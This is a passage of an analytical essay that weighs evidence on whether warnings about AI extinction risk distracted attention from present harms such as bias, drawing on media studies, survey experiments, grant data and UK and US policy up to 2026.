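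She describes herself as opposed to "discourses focused on distant and abstract potential outcomes of AI", and writes that the media's attention to apocalyptic futures led her to the project. Her position could have affected which articles she chose and how she read them, though it doesn't make her count of men wrong. She also wrongly describes FLI as Nick Bostrom's institute. This weakens her finding that all five articles mentioned people or organisations involved in effective altruism, because that finding depends on identifying affiliations correctly.

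In one of the five, a Guardian essay published on 15 May, the novelist Stephen Marche called talk of extinction a distraction and a form of advertising for technology companies. So at least one national newspaper had printed two of the four claims two weeks before the extinction statement.

Larger studies suggest that Horváthová was right about men, but the imbalance is much older than the alarm about extinction. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined which AI academics journalists cited in Britain and the United States over 30 years. According to Ryazanov and colleagues' summary, the ten most cited scholars took up 70% of the media space, and only 6% of the experts were women. Journalists who already relied on a few male professors to explain topics such as image recognition were likely to turn to similar people when covering extinction.

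Reporters had also relied on companies as sources for years. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* covers eight months of reporting in six British outlets in 2018. Its researchers found that a third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, five years before he signed FLI's letter.

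The industry's share seems to have been even larger at the New York Times in early 2024. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of the newspaper's articles from January to March and found that 67% of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. Of all the people mentioned, 61% worked for such companies and 3.5% came from civil society organisations.

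Barakat also looked at how reporters introduced their sources. They often called company employees "AI experts", but one article described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". They tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics, regardless of what those people had said. One reporter attributed warnings about lost jobs and disinformation to "civil society groups and academics" without naming any of them. Similarly, the Stochastic Parrots authors' proposals got less space than their anger.

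Barakat doesn't state how many articles she read, so it is hard to judge how reliable her 67% figure is. The figure also includes ordinary business news, in which company employees naturally appear. She works at a firm concerned with the politics of technology. Her suggestion that other newspapers are similar is a guess. Most importantly, a quotation from a company is not necessarily a warning about extinction. Gomez thought the subject absurd, and many executives just wanted to talk about their products.

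That is closer to what most earlier research found. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, cited a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Canadian researchers similarly found very few critical voices in their country's established media. Nielsen also mentioned the contrary view of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented an "AI panic" in which journalists put possible extinction ahead of discrimination and environmental damage. He thought the evidence favoured Gebru's complaint that news organisations hype each new wave of AI. But most of the studies he relied on predate ChatGPT, and he conceded that the early work on British headlines was closer to Weiss-Blatt's account.

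There is some evidence that an article's choice of sources affects how it presents AI. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, compared articles in elite American news media by whether they cited people directly invested in developing AI products, including university researchers, and found that the sources' position significantly influenced the coverage. Since academics can have a stake in these products, counting every professor as independent will understate the industry's influence.

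João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, they argue that these newspapers did more than promote AI. Journalists reported struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. But they treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain.

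Magalhães thinks this served the technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people calling for "radical resistance" to how companies develop AI. His complaint applies to both enthusiastic and frightened coverage, since both assume that someone will build AI. FLI could partly share the complaint, because it wrote its March 2023 letter to argue that companies could stop.

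### The risks they covered

If danger filled the headlines and companies supplied the quotations, one might expect present harms to have had little space. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found otherwise. They collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in six countries and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find those that reported a negative effect of AI. There were 12,385, about 40% of the articles they had been able to download. The model then sorted the effects into seven categories of risk. An article could count under several, so the shares add up to more than 100%. This table has the three categories that matter most here:

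| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as inequality, were the most covered overall, largely because nearly two thirds of the articles came from the United States. In four of the six countries, malicious uses such as disinformation and cyberattacks were the most covered.

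Most stories about losing control of AI would fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This category's share was highest in Israel, at 21.4%, and was 20.0% in the United States, almost the same as for discrimination. Even these figures overstate the coverage of extinction, because the category also includes ordinary weaknesses, such as easily broken chatbot safeguards. Some articles about fears of catastrophe would fall under malicious use instead, including a few about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

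The label "discrimination" is also misleading. Right-wing American outlets covered it in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-wing outlets, but the right-wing outlets were often concerned that AI was biased against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets were more likely to report on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, or on the arrest of Porcha Woodruff. Only stories of this second kind were what Buolamwini had been asking for, so the share of coverage that would have satisfied the critics is smaller than the table's figures for discrimination.

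Allaham and colleagues could not include most paywalled articles, and downloaded only 17.5% of the articles they had identified. The New York Times readers in Barakat's study may have read different coverage from what Allaham and colleagues analyzed. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 300 effects, so using a model is probably a smaller problem than the missing newspapers.

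The researchers counted different things, so their studies conflict less than they seem to. An article headed "AI could wipe out humanity, warns technology boss" might quote the boss in its second paragraph and then spend the rest on lost jobs and fake videos. Roe and Perkins would count it as impending danger, Barakat would count an industry source, and Allaham and colleagues would record socioeconomic harm and malicious use. Horváthová found several real articles with roughly this structure.

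The dates also explain some of the difference. Roe and Perkins, Horváthová, and Ryazanov and colleagues all covered news only up to the end of May 2023, when public alarm was probably near a peak. Allaham and colleagues averaged their results over almost three years, so a few months dominated by talk of extinction could have little effect on their totals. They also left out articles that reported no harm, so their percentages are shares of the negative news about AI. Their long list of harms is therefore compatible with the positive coverage Nielsen described.

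The remaining disagreement is about how prominently articles featured each risk. A headline reaches people who never open the article, so extinction could have had influence out of proportion to its share of the text. None of these researchers measured each risk's prominence across a whole sample of articles.

### What effect the critics had

Reporters regularly asked the critics for reactions, including to the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. The critics also made their case at length in Rolling Stone's profile of five researchers and in opinion pieces. One opinion piece in Scientific American argued that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography were the real threat. It also mentioned wage theft through software that manages workers, which few other articles covered.

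Being quoted shows that the critics had access to the press, but not that they influenced coverage. A reporter may add a sceptical paragraph to a story about extinction and change nothing else. Being quoted in response may even have kept the critics on the subject they wanted to leave, since a journalist looking for someone to answer Hinton would ask Whittaker about superintelligence rather than data workers.

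No published study seems to isolate the critics' effect on coverage. That would require estimating what journalists would have written if Gebru, Bender and the others had stayed silent. A researcher could start by recording which of all the articles about the letter and the statement quoted a critic, then checking whether the same reporters later wrote more about present harms. Even then, the reporters who called Gebru might already have been interested in bias.

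Changes in language are also hard to attribute to the critics. The Stochastic Parrots authors had objected to words that make software sound like a person. Ryazanov and colleagues found that sentences giving AI a human-like role, such as thinking or speaking, fell after ChatGPT's launch from 3.22% to 2.33% of sentences about AI. A later study of 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, concludes that language attributing a mind to AI was present but not dominant, and varied more by outlet than by region. These results are encouraging for the critics, but the drop began four months before their statement, and Ryazanov and colleagues think journalists may simply have started using the term "AI" in broader contexts.

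The critics' supporters thought the critics were losing the competition for attention. WIRED argued in August 2023 that doomsday talk had drowned out nearer concerns. In April 2024, BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* argued similarly that misinformation, privacy and the loss of creative work look "inconsequential" beside human annihilation.

To say that present harms were "drowned out" is too strong for the free news sites that Allaham and colleagues studied, where such harms were easy to find. It could still be true of particular newspapers or weeks. The answer also depends on whether one counts articles or their share of AI coverage, because that coverage grew. The sites in Ryazanov and colleagues' sample published 132 articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 afterwards. If the share about biased software had halved, from 10% to 5%, the number of such articles would still have risen from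 about 13 a month to 42.

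## Whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms

The distraction claim is that present harms would have received more attention, money or regulation without the warnings of 2023. It could be true even if attention to present harms rose, since attention might have risen faster without the warnings. A fall in attention wouldn't prove the claim, because people may have tired of reading about AI.

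Most critics didn't explain how the warnings would distract from present harms. One exception was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, one of the four a vice president at Google. They argued that attention is finite because governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't consider every risk, and funders follow society's priorities. People also "take cues from each other about what to attend to", so their attention concentrates on the same issues. For example, once a few ministers ask about extinction, others will want a briefing on it, and the officials who write it will have less time for biased hiring software.

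Richards and colleagues wrote that prioritising existential risk may hamper work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This seems wrong as a point about attention, because an hour spent on hiring software is also an hour not spent on runaway AI. It makes more sense as a point about policy. They feared that limits on releasing models openly, which might stop a dangerous system from spreading, would make AI less transparent and help monopolies. More attention wouldn't remove that conflict. But their claim also depends on their belief that extinction is very unlikely, and that work on present problems would help to prevent it anyway.

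The rival hypothesis is that worry about one AI risk raises worry about others. Someone who has read that AI might end humanity may find it easier to believe that AI can unfairly reject a mortgage application. The extra attention would then come from subjects unrelated to AI. Richards and colleagues partly accepted this, since they thought talk of rogue superintelligence could at least draw policymakers and the public to AI safety. Each hypothesis could also be true of a different group, if the warnings made the public more worried about all AI risks but narrowed ministers' agenda.

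### Experiments on the public

The best evidence on whether such warnings distract the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

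One group of participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat, another read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on these ratings, in scale points. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and a dash marks an outcome the study did not measure.

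| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% level, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

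The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. Five of the six figures in the other three rows are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. If the headlines had also distracted people, most of those figures should be negative. The results mildly support the rival hypothesis and do not support distraction.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against 0.05). Critics would predict this kind of effect, since losing a job to software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of the world. But it did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger and asked everyone to rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Study 2 was also the only one with British participants, who may have reacted differently. Hoes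 and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is fair, but the title of their paper is slightly stronger.

In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is hard to take literally if existential harm means the end of humanity. Hoes interpreted the result cautiously, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

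Arvind Narayanan, who had complained with Sayash Kapoor in 2023 that science-fiction worries diverted resources, praised Hoes and Gilardi's paper and said he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the coalitions that influence policy, but thought the warnings had not caused a distraction there either. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

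### What a survey can't show

A participant can rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked people in the first two studies to rank risks, which forces a choice, but they used the ratings to test the distraction claim.

The experiments also leave out the cue-taking that Richards and colleagues described. Each participant read five headlines alone and answered questions about them, while editors see what rival newspapers are running and foundation staff hear what other foundations are funding, over many months. A small shift in opinion could fade within a week, but if editors and foundations follow their peers, it could equally become a large shift in coverage or grants.

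The experiment's timing is also a problem, because by February 2024 most participants had presumably heard that AI might be catastrophic. If the warnings had already distracted people in 2023, the control group would have been distracted too, and five more headlines might have had little further effect.

The experiments are still relevant despite these limits. Dylan Baker of DAIR had said that the extinction statement drew both the public and regulators away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the claim about the public, but much weaker evidence about regulators.

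### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues found the distraction claim largely unsupported, but they relied heavily on an analysis that Grunewald published in late 2023, so the two verdicts are not independent. Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people worried about existential risk. He looked at five kinds of evidence: new policies, internet searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics researchers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. He thought each was weak alone but that together they gave some reason to doubt the claim.

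For the searches, Grunewald used Google data from January 2022 onwards. Interest in almost everything to do with AI rose after ChatGPT, so a simple correlation between searches for existential risk and searches for algorithmic bias would mean little. He therefore assumed that general interest in AI affects both, and estimated what remained after allowing for it. In a linear form, the model would be

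Y = bX + cA + U,

where Y is interest in, say, algorithmic bias, X is interest in existential risk, A is interest in AI generally, and U is everything else. The distraction claim predicts that b is negative. Grunewald measured b in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 is modest, about enough to move a topic from its median week to its 62nd percentile.

He estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk lowered interest in copyright by 0.3, and raised interest in Emily Bender by 0.4 and in the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. He considered copyright the one possible case of distraction, but his estimate for searches on "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1 (95% interval −0.24 to −0.02). He found no clear effect on the other ten of his 14 topics.

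The two that rose were a critic and a campaign group, while the two that fell were topics. Journalists covering the extinction warnings often asked the critics for a response, and readers may then have looked them up without learning much about biased software. Twitter followings have the same problem. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker all gained followers quickly around the time of the warnings, which shows that the warnings didn't silence them but is weaker evidence of how much attention went to the people they were speaking for. However, the estimate for algorithmic bias itself was +0.2, and its interval only just included zero.

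The model is valid only if nothing else affects both kinds of search. A televised hearing at which witnesses discussed extinction and discrimination would raise both, and the rise in one would appear in the model as an effect of the other. Grunewald admitted that there were probably confounders like this. His check on the model also found, oddly, that interest in existential risk seemed to slightly reduce interest in Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The search term "copyright" is also a poor measure, since people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI.

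The grants are easier to interpret. Grunewald collected awards by two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, to three organisations that work on present harms. These are the cases in which the same foundation gave money both before and during 2023:

| Recipient | Foundation | 2021 grant | 2023 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $570,000 over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years |
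| DAIR | Ford | $1 million over 3 years | $1.1 million over 2 years |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $200,000 over 2 years | $350,000 over 2 years |

All three annual rates rose, and the Algorithmic Justice League's nearly quadrupled, from $114,000 to about $443,000. MacArthur also gave the League $500,000 over two years in 2023. The two Ford grants date from August, after the extinction statement, but the MacArthur grants may have come before the warnings. On 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period.

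DAIR's funding position was weaker than the table suggests. MacArthur had given it $1 million over two years in 2021, and Grunewald's list has no renewal. Together the two foundations' 2021 grants came to about $833,000 a year, compared with $550,000 a year from the new Ford grant. The drop may only reflect timing, since renewals can take months, but the comparison depends heavily on which grants are counted.

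Nobody knows what these organisations would have received without the warnings, but the figures are some evidence against the view that alarm about extinction would quickly deprive them of funding. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn gave much larger sums to AI safety, but this took money from work on bias only if they would otherwise have funded that work, which seems doubtful.

The environmental comparison is the weakest of the five. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and one could argue that climate change has taken attention from it. Grunewald cited an expert who disagreed, because rich countries had dealt with much of their air pollution before they began to worry about the climate. But Grunewald noted that pollution could have fallen even if climate change was a distraction. The comparison therefore can't settle much, even about pollution.

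His data also end about eight months after the pause letter, which is long enough to see a collapse in interest. Laws, budgets and careers take longer to change, so policy since then is better evidence.

### National policy since 2023

Grunewald's best policy evidence was the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, and it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. American officials had evidently been able to address both kinds of risk in the same document. Joy Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive".

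The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms that President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If concern about existential risk had been drawing attention away from present harms in Washington, one would have expected the safety tests to survive and the sections on bias to go, but the revocation removed both.

Trump gave the same reasons for revoking many of Biden's orders, and they were not about extinction. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) begins by attacking "diversity, equity, and inclusion" for replacing merit with "a divisive and dangerous preferential hierarchy". Work on algorithmic discrimination therefore faced opposition to DEI as well as general hostility to regulation. People who objected to this work on principle would have opposed it even if warnings about extinction had not drawn attention away from it.

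Britain supports the critics' argument better. When Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute, its job was to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. On 14 February 2025 the next government's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

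Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he added in a statement to Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had always had (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That may be true of the staff, but the government had told the public something different in 2023. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" by the change (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

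In place of bias, though, the institute was to concentrate mainly on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than existential risk. Fraud and abuse images are present harms, and a new team would work on them with the Home Office. In each case a criminal is to blame, whereas the culprit behind biased hiring software is more likely to be an employer, a software company or the government itself. Kyle also said that dangers might come "from the models themselves", citing a report led by Yoshua Bengio, so loss of control stayed on the list.

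Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations" of such a body. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, some of them British, considered bias, misinformation and job losses among the most pressing risks of AI, though they might still have wanted a different body to handle those risks.

Kyle said his department, DSIT, was instead dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that systems are safe and reliable, and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts the challenge's grants at just over £465,000 in total. DSIT plans to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2030, about 130 times that total every year.

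The comparison is unfair to the government because the grant scheme is only part of its work on discrimination. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which supported the challenge, have their own budgets and legal powers. Testing advanced models is also expensive. But if ministers move a subject out of a well-funded institute and say a scheme of this size will now cover it, it is reasonable to suspect that the subject has become a lower priority.

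Attention to present harms lost ground mainly to security and economic growth. Kyle announced the AI Safety Institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and the press release is full of promises about growth. The Paris summit, held the same week, also gave more space to investment than to either extinction risk or present harms. In 2025, people worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination were both losing to governments that wanted more AI quickly.

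### Where the two agendas conflict

By late 2026 governments were again paying attention to the risk of losing control of AI. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents, and a plan to consider how companies should report near misses. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance faster than human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The distraction claim is worth re-examining because governments now take the warnings more seriously than they did in 2023.

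American legislation shows how a trade-off could happen. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft in September also combined new powers over dangerous models with a provision overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

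Suppose Congress passed a bill of this kind, and the frozen laws included a state's protections against biased software. People who fear extinction would gain audits, and the people those laws protected would lose their protection. This would be a much more serious form of distraction than anything a newspaper headline could cause, because people could trade away protections against present harms without forgetting about those harms.

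So far the safety groups have not accepted that bargain, though politicians could still make it without them. One of the groups complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the Senate that called the risks from advanced AI "catastrophic and plausibly existential" (ARI 2026). The Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety signed it, and so did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause, whose usual concerns are more immediate. The signatories asked Congress to set binding safety standards and to leave states free to go further.

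Swoboda and colleagues concede a smaller conflict of the same kind. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from their training data, while someone worried about a system with dangerous goals may think this does nothing to reduce that danger. A company's staff must divide their time between the two problems. But liability, independent audits and whistleblower protection would serve both groups, so the size of the conflict depends on which policies a government is considering.

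### The critics' best remaining reply

The critics can answer that a few hundred ministers, officials, foundation staff and editors decide which AI harms get an inquiry or a budget, and that these people may have changed their priorities while the public stayed as worried about jobs and bias as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

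This is a good reply, but it doesn't make the claim true, and some of those few hundred people had heard the critics' warning. The House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term security risks it listed included cyber-attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, which is close to the list Kyle later gave the AI Security Institute. Legislators who turn their attention from extinction to more immediate issues therefore won't necessarily address discrimination.

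Much of the data needed to test the reply exists or would be cheap to collect:

- **Legislators.** Parliamentary records show who asked about what, and when. If the claim is right, members who started asking about extinction in 2023 should have asked fewer questions about bias afterwards than similar members who didn't.
- **Regulators.** Agencies could publish how many staff work on discrimination, surveillance and advanced models, and how many cases they bring. A cut in the first two soon after a new duty on advanced models would support the critics, especially if the agency's total budget had not fallen.
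- **Funders.** A study would need every large foundation's grants over several years, including those that Ford and MacArthur turned down. The telling cases are foundations that took up existential risk after 2023, because money from new donors may not have displaced anything.
- **Editors.** Researchers could follow individual reporters, and compare what they wrote about present harms before and after they began to cover extinction.

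An experiment on officials would provide even better evidence. Researchers could send legislators' offices a briefing on either extinction or an unrelated subject, then invite all of them to a meeting on biased software a month later. If the offices that received the extinction briefing were less likely to attend, this would be the kind of evidence for the distraction claim that has been missing since 2023. Critics would have reason to welcome the warnings if those offices were more likely to attend.
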